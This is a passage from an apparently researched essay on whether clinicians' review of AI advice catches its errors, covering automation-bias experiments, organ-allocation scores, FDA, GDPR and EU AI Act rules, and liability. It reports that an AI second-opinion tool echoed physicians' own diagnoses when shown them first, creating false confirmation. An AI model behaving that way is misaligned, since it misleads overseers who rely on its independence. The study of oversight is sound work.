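In the British survey about livers, 87% of respondents wanted a committee to be able to override the AI. An override protects patients only if the people who can use it notice the tool's mistakes. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians advice that contains errors and counting how many of the errors they catch. Most of these experiments concern diagnosis, where advice can be checked against a right answer.

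### Two experiments from 2023

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

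Experience helped radiologists catch wrong suggestions, but even very experienced radiologists often missed them. They classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion they were shown was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%, and they were more likely than the others to follow a wrong suggestion that was too high on the scale.

These figures compare right advice with wrong advice rather than with no advice, so the radiologists might have misread some of the 12 mammograms anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated. It was wrong in 30% of cases, and few hospitals would keep a real system with that error rate.

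Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, measured clinicians' performance without AI advice as well as with it. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to work out why patients had acute respiratory failure, using written cases with chest X-rays. They assigned each clinician two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model they had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one such model that rated pneumonia as very likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the model relied on.

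| Clinicians | No advice | Right advice (or standard model) | Wrong advice (or biased model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: inexperienced | – | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch: moderately experienced | – | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch: very experienced | – | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Jabbour: no explanation | 73.0% | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Jabbour: with heatmap | 73.0% | 77.4% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered the accuracy of Jabbour's clinicians by about 11 percentage points, although they had the patient's history, test results and X-ray in front of them. Adding heatmaps raised it by about two points, which could have been chance. Some heatmaps highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which has nothing to do with pneumonia, but clinicians would recognise this as a warning only if they asked why the model was using that part of the image. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging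 are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heatmap-style explanation brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

A tool can still be worth using if it is seldom wrong. In Jabbour's experiment, a standard prediction without an explanation raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 points, and a biased one lowered it by 11.3. If a share *q* of a tool's predictions were biased, the average change would be 2.9(1 − *q*) − 11.3*q*, which reaches zero when *q* is about 20%. Below that, clinicians would do better with the tool on average, but some patients could still be worse off. If all the biased predictions were about people over 80, for example, their diagnoses would get worse while younger patients' diagnoses improved.

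### Missed cancers and false alarms

The effect of a tool's mistake seems to depend on whether it is a false alarm or a miss. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a small study from July 2026 by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten mammogram readers went through a set of cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. Where the tool missed the cancer, the share of cancers the readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Where it raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% without it. The readers could apparently dismiss a mark they disagreed with, but were much worse at noticing that one was missing.

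False alarms can mislead inexperienced readers, though. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI flagged something harmless as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as normal, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times.

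AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* uses eye-tracking data from the Nottingham study to attribute the missed cancers to readers looking less carefully when the tool had marked nothing, but the changes in gaze look too small to explain the misses. Readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on what appears to be the same study, also links the shorter gazes to false alarms and not to missed cancers. Perhaps the readers looked in the right place and took the absence of a mark as reassurance.

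A ranking that puts a patient too low makes this second kind of error, and so does an offer filter that excludes a kidney the patient would have wanted. The surgeon never receives the excluded offer, and so is in a worse position to catch the error than the mammogram readers, who had every image on the screen.

### Physicians advised by a language model

The newest experiments use language models, whose output includes fluent explanations and can include cited sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from a system called CORA and the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited. The physicians rated whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.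 The researchers planted no errors, so all the wrong answers CORA gave were its own mistakes.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The more interesting results come from the cases where only one of the two, the physician or CORA, was right at first:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
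| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

These physicians checked the sources the system cited, as careful reviewers should. They nearly always kept a correct answer when the sources seemed irrelevant, but when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, they abandoned the correct one about two times in three.

The last row comes from only 48 decisions, and the citations may not have caused the difference. A physician whom CORA's answer had already persuaded might have judged its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues tried to prevent this by reminding people, above every rating, to judge the source separately from the answer.

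### When reviewers reject good advice

In the same experiment, physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times, but the opposite failure was more common. In 61 cases, they were wrong at first and did not end up with the right answer even though CORA had it. CORA alone was about 87.5% accurate on the 192 questions that three physicians had rated, while physicians using it were 82.6% accurate across the whole study. The two sets of questions are not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that CORA alone would have done better than the physicians who reviewed its answers.

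An earlier trial found a much larger gap. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could consult a language model with physicians who had only the usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group, but access to it barely improved the physicians' scores.

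Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), used the same cases to test whether a better procedure would help. The physician and a specially instructed version of GPT-4 each assessed the case, and the software then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. The seventy physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's opinion, and 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly better than the physicians who used it. Much of the waste in the earlier trial was therefore probably avoidable. The AI still did some harm. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they consulted it and fell in 8%.

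The trial also found a problem with using AI for a second opinion. The AI's answer was supposed to be independent, but in a sample of 58 cases, it contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. When the physician went first, the AI had been given the physician's answer and seems to have repeated much of it, which a physician could easily mistake for confirmation.

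Reviewers' rejections of a tool's good advice matter more as the tool improves. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists diagnosis, the choice of tests and treatment recommendations among the tasks in which language models have reportedly outperformed physicians. Suppose a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases, and a reviewer corrects three of its five errors but also overturns four of its right answers. Together they get 94 cases right, one fewer than the tool alone. A reviewer of a very good tool helps only by overruling it rarely and for good reasons, such as having information that the tool lacks.

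### Tools for deciding on an organ offer

Transplant centres decline many kidneys that do well in other patients. UNOS has built a tool to inform these decisions, which shows clinicians how long a patient would probably wait for another offer and how likely the patient is to survive the next three years without a transplant. UNOS reports that 15 transplant programmes tried it in 2022, and that acceptance of offers staff viewed in the mobile app rose from 16.8% to 19.7%.

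That is about a sixth more acceptances, but a before-and-after figure cannot separate the tool's effect from other changes, and accepting more kidneys is not the same as making better decisions. The tool is meant to increase the acceptance and use of kidneys, according to OPTN's *Predictive Analytics in DonorNet*. Both of its predictions describe what a patient could lose by waiting, and neither describes how well the offered kidney would work. That may be a sensible correction for centres that are too cautious, but someone decided that they needed correcting and chose which numbers to show them for that purpose.

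Two other models have been compared only with past decisions. *Decision support for organ offers in liver transplantation* covers 650,832 offers made between 2008 and 2013. Centres accepted only 10% of offers where the model predicted that accepting would add more than a year to the patient's life. Where it predicted any gain, three-year survival was 80% after an acceptance and 66% after a decline. Bad decisions can't be assumed to explain the whole gap, because surgeons may have declined for patients who were sicker in ways the model missed. *A kidney offer acceptance decision tool* estimated what would have happened if centres had accepted 5,000 kidney offers that they declined. Accepting would typically have improved patients' chance of survival, but the advantage shrank or disappeared for lower-quality kidneys and for high-priority patients, so many of those refusals may have been right.

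*The Influence of AI Support on Surgeons' Decision-Making in Kidney Transplant Cases*, by Getahun, Babaee and colleagues, describes a trial now under way in which surgeons in a simulator decide whether to accept a kidney. They see an AI score before they decide, after they decide, or not at all. The researchers will compare the surgeons' choices with real decisions and real outcomes. The outcomes are the better standard, because some of the real refusals may have been mistakes.

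### A misread scan and a disputed weight

All of these experiments require cases with a right answer. A mammogram has a correct category, and a patient either has pneumonia or does not. There is no comparable right answer to whether urgency should count for 40% or 50% of a lung score. An experiment in which clinicians catch two-thirds of a tool's errors therefore gives no estimate of how many would notice a value choice they disagree with.

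Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that, in research on clinical AI, measures such as trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to show when the AI is useful. With a ranking tool, people also disagree about which task it should perform. If the British liver score predicted five-year survival perfectly, a surgeon who always agreed with it would get full marks in an experiment on predicting five-year survival, but the experiment would not account for the decades that a 30-year-old stood to gain.

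A value choice usually shows up as a pattern across many patients, so clinicians may miss it even if their concern for their patients and views about fairness make them better at noticing value choices than misread scans. Jabbour's clinicians each saw only three predictions from the biased model, which gave them little chance to work out that it had a rule about age. A liver surgeon who sees one named patient at a time has the same difficulty. The effect of age in the British score became obvious only through a web app.

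An experiment could test this without anyone having to say which weight is correct:

1. Transplant clinicians choose between pairs of invented patients, and the researchers estimate how much weight each clinician gives to urgency. Some pairs appear twice, to show how consistent the answers are.
2. Some weeks later, the clinicians review rankings from a tool. At random, the tool uses either the clinician's own weight or a very different one, in cases close enough for the weight to change the order. A few rankings contain a plain error, such as an incompatible blood type.
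3. Some clinicians see only the top patient. Others see the whole list, and others see the list with a note of the weight at which the order would reverse.
4. The researchers count the objections and ask for the reasons.

The invented lung patients from the beginning, A and B, would make a suitable pair because their order depends on the weight. If clinicians caught the wrong blood types but objected to a weight that wasn't their own no more often than to one that was, their review would be a check on errors but not on values. If the note about the reversal made them object, adding it would be an easy way to improve the software. People in the kidney surveys often changed their answers to repeated questions, so the researchers would have to allow for some objections that don't reflect real disagreement.

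### Time, information, power and feedback

Reviewers need time, but these experiments did not compare rushed reviewers with unhurried ones, so they offer little evidence about how time pressure affects review. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial on Jabbour's study which says that time pressure is likely to make automation bias worse. That is plausible, but it is an opinion. Everett's physicians spent more than ten minutes on each written case. A British surgeon has 45 minutes to answer a liver offer and must also assess a donor and a patient. Advice also takes time to read. In the Nottingham study, cases with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none.

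The evidence is better for information that does not come from the tool itself. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians who had training in AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both aids together, so either could have produced the gain. The traffic light is also machine advice, and it would probably stay green if all three models shared ChatGPT's error.

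Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view, especially if it came with an explanation. In Everett's study, physicians did no worse when the AI gave its opinion first, and they did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The results are compatible because deferring to a tool that is usually right raises scores. A hospital that wants the best average result may prefer to show the advice first, but one that wants clinicians to check the tool should ask for their opinion first.

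Every participant in these experiments could change an answer without penalty, so the results are weak evidence of how surgeons would review a tool's output if they could decline an organ but not redirect it, or if they worried about how jurors would view a decision to ignore the computer. People who cannot act on an objection will probably stop looking for reasons to object, but that needs testing.

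Doctors may not notice that a tool is wrong even when they see how their patients fare. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) told 105 physicians that an AI had classified 60 imaginary patients as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. The classification was false, since in both groups 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterward, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

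The physicians' own treatment decisions helped to hide the error. At those rates of treatment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover and about 48% of the others, so the AI's labels would seem correct to a physician who compared the two groups. A fair comparison would have included only the treated patients in each group. In a second experiment with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated it 68 for one group and 47 for the other. On average, they had left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had few chances to see people recover without the drug.

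These were imaginary patients with an invented disease, and the physicians knew only their label and outcome, whereas a real doctor would know much more. But the same problem exists in real organ allocation. Patients whom a score ranks low get fewer organs and die more often, which can make the low rank look like a good prediction. Individual clinicians can't easily detect this from their own cases, so somebody should compare similar patients across many decisions and give clinicians the result.

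### Ben Green's criticism of oversight policies

Findings like these have led some people to doubt that anyone should rely on a human reviewer. AHRQ, a US government agency for health-care research, notes that the approach assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made the fullest case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot spot and correct a system's errors, as the policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look safe. Agencies and vendors can then adopt these systems and let the reviewer take the blame.

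Green proposes moving the main check from the individual to the institution. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to show why the algorithm is appropriate and provide evidence that the planned human review works. The public could then examine the agency's case and approve or reject it.

Poor review is better than none only where reviewers stop more wrong answers than right ones, and Green demands evidence of this before anyone relies on them. Chanda's physicians kept their right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong, and without them all 48 errors would have stood. But they also blocked many of CORA's good answers.

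A second reply is that review can improve. The traffic-light trial and Everett's procedure both raised physicians' scores, and clinicians have training and information that many officials who oversee government software lack. These are good reasons not to dismiss human review in medicine. But Vinas and colleagues had already run their experiment on ordinary internet users, and the physicians made the same mistake as those users.

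Defenders can also point out that people may behave differently at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether doctors in a real clinical trial were adopting a chatbot's assessments, and found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had its help and those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against blind copying, but doctors ignoring the chatbot could also explain the result.

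The hardest objection for Green seems to be that institutions also fail at oversight. The designers of the British liver score kept the five-year cap despite a patient group's warning, and a public approval process might have kept it too. But the people in that process could have changed the cap, which a surgeon responding to an offer of a liver cannot do. Under Green's scheme, they would also have had to defend the cap before the score was used to allocate any livers.

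## Legal rules that depend on whether a person reviewed the output

Several laws make legal consequences depend on whether a person reviewed the output, but don't require the evidence that Green calls for. Review by a professional can exempt a software maker from regulation under one law and make no difference under another. If a patient is harmed, whether the professional agreed with the software's output can also matter in court.

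### The American exemption for advice a doctor can check

In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption. Software qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
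2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a single test result, a diagnosis or a published guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, and not rely primarily on it when deciding about an individual patient.

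The thinking is presumably that a doctor who can check the advice will stop a bad recommendation before it reaches the patient, so the agency has less need to check the software first.

A maker cannot qualify just by labelling its software "advisory". The FDA recommends explaining in plain language how the method works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in tests, and warning the user when a patient's record lacks something the software needs. In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the fourth condition because doctors cannot find out which facts it used or which most influenced the result. APACHE's makers kept their coefficients secret. The guidance still allows this, but the maker has to explain the basis of the advice in some other way.

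The exemption gives makers a good reason to be open, and also a reason to present a product as a set of suggestions, because a regulated device may need the agency's clearance or approval before sale. The fourth condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible. The guidance says some developers may need to test usability, but it sets no minimum for how many errors doctors must catch. A chatbot that cites its sources seems close to what the condition describes, yet the dermatology physicians who checked such sources often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

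The January 2026 guidance also makes room for software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The agency's examples show where this leniency stops:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning | Risk of death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |
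| Risk of future heart trouble, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same risk for the next 24 hours |
| One recommended course of care for chronic low back pain | The same for acute back pain after an injury |
| One recommended antibiotic, from symptoms and history | The same, if the software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

Three of the four pairs depend at least partly on urgency. The FDA reasons that automation bias gets worse when a doctor has to act quickly, because there is too little time to consider anything else. It therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth condition. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth but still did not say when a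 decision counts as time-critical.

That gap matters for organ offers because an American centre has an hour to give its first answer. If that makes the decision time-critical, software that recommends accepting or declining an offer cannot use the exemption, however clearly it explains its recommendations. Otherwise, it might qualify. The lung-transplant example in the table doesn't settle the question because it concerns planning before an offer arrives.

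The exemption fits the match run poorly. Its conditions describe advice about one patient's care, and patient A's surgeon has no recommendation about patient B to review. The exemption is sensible for advice about a single patient, at least when the doctor has time to review it. But none of the four conditions requires a maker to identify which numbers in a formula were value choices, so even a doctor who reads the whole explanation might mistake a weight based on a value choice for an empirical finding.

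### When a score is already a decision

European data protection law also began by distinguishing software that decides from software that advises. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Organisations might hope to avoid this rule by having one company calculate a score and another company's staff make the formal decision.

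The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

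The Court held that Article 22 has three conditions, and that SCHUFA's scoring met all of them:

- There must be a decision. The Court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's score was an automated profile of the person.
- It must affect the person significantly. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

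The Court treated producing a score as itself an automated decision when a bank "draws strongly" on the score, so that it has a determining role. The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA, which produced the score, would not have to explain its method, and the bank generally lacked the information to explain it.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that provides suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Decisions based on health data face further restrictions.

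Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision-making under the GDPR*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that the ruling could apply to companies whose automated support other organisations rely on to make healthcare decisions. The European Commission has since proposed rewriting Article 22 so that it is no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states left out the rewrite.

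### An organ ranking under the SCHUFA test

The following is analysis, not a court ruling. The SCHUFA judgment does not govern the American scores or bind British courts, so this example assumes that an EU country ranks patients A and B with a formula like the American lung score.

The first condition seems easy to meet, because the Court's idea of a decision includes a calculated score. The second is probably met too. Hospital staff enter the data and a committee chose the weights, just as people designed SCHUFA's method, but no person considers A and B before the computer ranks them. As for the third, losing the chance of a lung is at least as serious as being refused a loan.

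How strongly anyone "draws on" the ranking depends on the patient. Patient A ranks high, but A's surgeon can decline the lung, and surgeons decline many organs, so the rank does not settle whether A will receive it. Patient B ranks low and gets no offer while the patients above B are still considering theirs, and no doctor reviews that result. B's position is close to that of the loan applicant with a low score, so B would have the better claim under Article 22, although the usual legal idea of human review is the surgeon looking at A's offer.

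If the organisation that runs the list both calculates the ranking and sends the offers, it has made the automated decision itself, and the Court's reasoning about third parties in SCHUFA is not needed. The organisation would therefore gain little by objecting that the bank in SCHUFA used a score to decide about the person scored, whereas A's surgeon decides nothing about B.

The organization could argue instead that staff often depart from the list. If coordinators placed a fifth of kidneys out of sequence, the ranking would be less decisive and a patient's claim would be weaker, so the organization would oddly benefit from its staff ignoring the rules.

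B would not get the lung just by winning the argument. A national transplant law might well authorise the ranking, but it would then need suitable safeguards. According to the CJEU, these must include at least the right to obtain human intervention from the organisation responsible, to express one's view and to challenge the decision. The surgeon's power to decline A's offer gives B none of these rights, whereas an appeals panel that could correct B's score would. B could also ask for meaningful information about the logic of the ranking. Sarah Meredith wanted an explanation and an appeal from the British liver scheme but could get neither.

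The judgment changes the incentives for both the users and the makers of a score. An organisation that uses one now has to show that its staff give real weight to other factors, because a signature at the end is no longer enough. The maker is legally safer if its customers don't rely heavily on the score. In lending, this may lead to more careful decisions or just to more paperwork. In organ allocation, giving staff more freedom to depart from the score would make the ranking less automatic, but also less consistent and harder for patients to check.

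### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, and a maker cannot take a system out of that category by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation, explain that the category depends on what a system is for, which a person's involvement does not change. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would make little sense for that oversight to exempt them.

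In one of the draft's examples, software listens to waiting emergency calls and alerts a human call-taker to the life-threatening ones. The system is high-risk even though the call-taker decides which call to answer first. Software that ranks people for a limited number of home-care hours is also high-risk.

A maker can still gain from how it describes a product under the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks. The draft contrasts two chatbots that help an official who decides on benefits. One answers legal questions about the applicant's case and is high-risk, because its answers materially influence the decision. The other supplies facts such as the applicant's age and is exempt. If a maker split a ranking tool into small parts that each looked preparatory, the Commission would assess the parts together. Systems that profile people also cannot use the exemption.

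A program that predicts patients' survival to rank them for organs would therefore probably be high-risk, either as a medical device or by analogy with the home-care example. It is less certain that every organ ranking counts as AI. The Act covers systems that infer their outputs, and its recitals exclude those that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A formula that adds a point for each year of waiting looks like such a rule, while a survival model fitted to data is more likely to count as AI. If that reading is right, the Act could cover one score and not another because their designers calculated the numbers differently, even if both scores involve equally important value choices.

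For systems inside the category, the Act divides oversight between two parties:

- Providers, who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market under their own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 14, the overseers have to be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Deployers, such as hospitals that use the system, must assign oversight under Article 26 to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority".

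"Authority" is the most useful word here, because a surgeon who may only decline an organ can disregard the ranking for one patient but cannot reverse it, and has no authority over patients lower on the list. If a ranking counts as high-risk, its overseer would arguably have to be someone at the allocating organisation who can correct a patient's place. The Act also lets oversight vary with the risk and the context, so the organisation could reply that letting each surgeon rearrange the list would make it less fair. That is reasonable, but the organisation should not then name the surgeon as the ranking's overseer.

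None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national supervisors that were not ready in time.

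The same law softened organisations' general duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. They now have to take measures to support that understanding. Deployers of high-risk systems will still need competent overseers once Article 26 applies, but hospitals have less legal reason to start training them now.

### Liability for defective software

Patients who are harmed in the meantime may be able to claim compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which left unclear whether software was a product.

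An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

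A clinician's review does little to protect the maker from liability here. If a defect and a doctor's mistake together injure a patient, the doctor's part does not reduce what the maker owes the patient. National law may let the maker recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital. The maker could still argue that its product was not defective because the instructions told doctors to check every result. But courts must also consider how people can be expected to use a product. The experiments on automation bias would help a patient argue that the maker should have expected doctors to follow wrong advice.

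The Directive applies more easily to errors than to value choices. A score looks defective if it lowered a patient's priority because its survival models were inconsistent with each other, as the British liver score did for patients with cancer. A five-year time horizon that works as a committee specified is much harder to call defective, since some patients will rank low under any horizon. The patient would also have to link the low rank to the loss of a particular organ and to harm that the organ would have prevented.

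It is also uncertain whether the Directive would apply to a public body that writes its own ranking software, because the Directive covers products supplied or used in the course of a commercial activity. It would much more clearly apply to a company that sells a prediction tool to hospitals.

### What mock jurors make of a disagreement

Claims against clinicians usually turn on whether they took reasonable care, and in the United States a jury may decide that. Researchers have begun to test how a tool's advice affects jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public. They read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed in one case and an abnormality in the chest in another. The researchers assigned participants at random to one of five versions:

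- The radiologist used no AI.
- The AI missed the abnormality too.
- The AI found it.
- The last two versions again, with the AI's error rate added.

Participants were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality when the AI had found it. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, from AZmed, which sells imaging software, reports that 72.9% judged against the radiologist in that version. The researchers warned that a radiologist who misses something an AI caught could fare worse in court than one who misses it without AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors were less severe if they knew how often the AI was wrong.

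An invented example shows why the tool's error rate should matter. Suppose a tool flags 100 scans and only 10 show a real bleed. A radiologist reviews them all and dismisses 80 of the 90 false alarms, but also two of the real bleeds. Jurors who hear only that the computer was right and the doctor wrong will find those two mistakes hard to excuse, but if they also learn that nine in ten flags are false, they can see why the doctor had got used to dismissing flags.

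If the radiologist in the same example had accepted every flag, 80 more patients would have had unnecessary follow-up, but neither bleed would have led to a lawsuit. Unnecessary scans cost money and cause worry, but patients seldom sue over them. Agreeing with the tool's alarms is therefore legally safer for the radiologist, even when the radiologist's own judgment is usually better. The pressure to agree is weaker when the tool finds nothing, because a doctor who orders a scan anyway takes little legal risk.

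Some of the same researchers tested a possible remedy in 2026. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people read one of two versions of a case in which an AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal but the radiologist concluded there was no bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of the first group said the radiologist had failed to meet the duty of care, compared with about 53% of the second.

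If the groups were about equal in size, chance could move that 22-point gap by roughly 11 points either way, so the effect is probably real but may be much smaller or larger. The radiologist reached the same conclusion in both versions, so jurors were responding to the procedure. Their response could do some good if it leads doctors to form an opinion first, but it could also encourage hospitals to record two readings when the second is only a glance.

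AJMC (2026) cautions that the results may not generalise or predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses something. Real jurors hear from expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other. Neither experiment included a clinician who gave up a correct opinion to follow a tool's mistake, so the results don't show how jurors would treat someone who deferred too much.

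Organ offers create different pressures. A surgeon who accepts a poor kidney may have to explain a failed transplant, but one who declines a good kidney usually hears no complaint, because American centres don't have to tell the patient about the offer. Software that recommended accepting would leave a record that a patient's family could later use in court. That record might lead an overcautious centre to accept more kidneys, which could be good. It might also make a surgeon hesitate to decline for a sound reason that the software couldn't take into account, such as how frail the patient looked that morning.

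### Trained, licensed and closest to the patient

Defenders of making the clinician's review decisive usually argue that clinicians are the right people to trust with it because they have years of training, can lose their licence, and know the patient. The FDA applies the same reasoning in its exemption, which covers only software for people whom a state or similar body has licensed, registered or certified to provide care, so software that advises patients or their families directly does not qualify.

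Legal rules that rely on a doctor's review have considerable merit. A licensed doctor has a duty to the patient that a software company may not have, and can examine the patient and notice that a prediction rests on an old blood test. Naming the doctor in advance also gives the law a way around the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed to a decision.

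A licence to practise medicine does not show that its holder knows how a score was built, and it gives them no power to change the score. Licensed professionals also differ in their training. The FDA's definition includes pharmacists, social workers and technologists as well as physicians, and some may be unable to check a tool that a specialist with an equally valid licence could check in a minute.

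Closeness to the patient is an advantage when the decision concerns that patient alone, but A's surgeon has no such closeness to B.

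## Arguments for holding designers, reviewers or institutions responsible

The law can require a clinician to review a score, but that does not settle whether the clinician deserves blame for its effects. Suppose patient B dies waiting for a lung that went to patient A. B's family might blame the surgeon who accepted the lung, the committee that set the weights, the programmers or the whole network. They might conclude that nobody is to blame.

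*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), a study of failures in large organisations, gives a test that helps compare these answers. People are morally responsible for an outcome to the extent that something they did or failed to do helped cause it, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. People who had only bad options are still responsible for how they chose among them.

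Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. B's death has many causes, including the illness and the shortage of donors. There are far fewer causes if the outcome is described as "B ranked below A because urgency counted for half the score", and the family can find out who chose that weight.

### The last free choice

People who hold the reviewing clinician responsible seem to reason like this:

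1. No organ reaches a patient unless a clinician accepts it.
2. The clinician is free to refuse.
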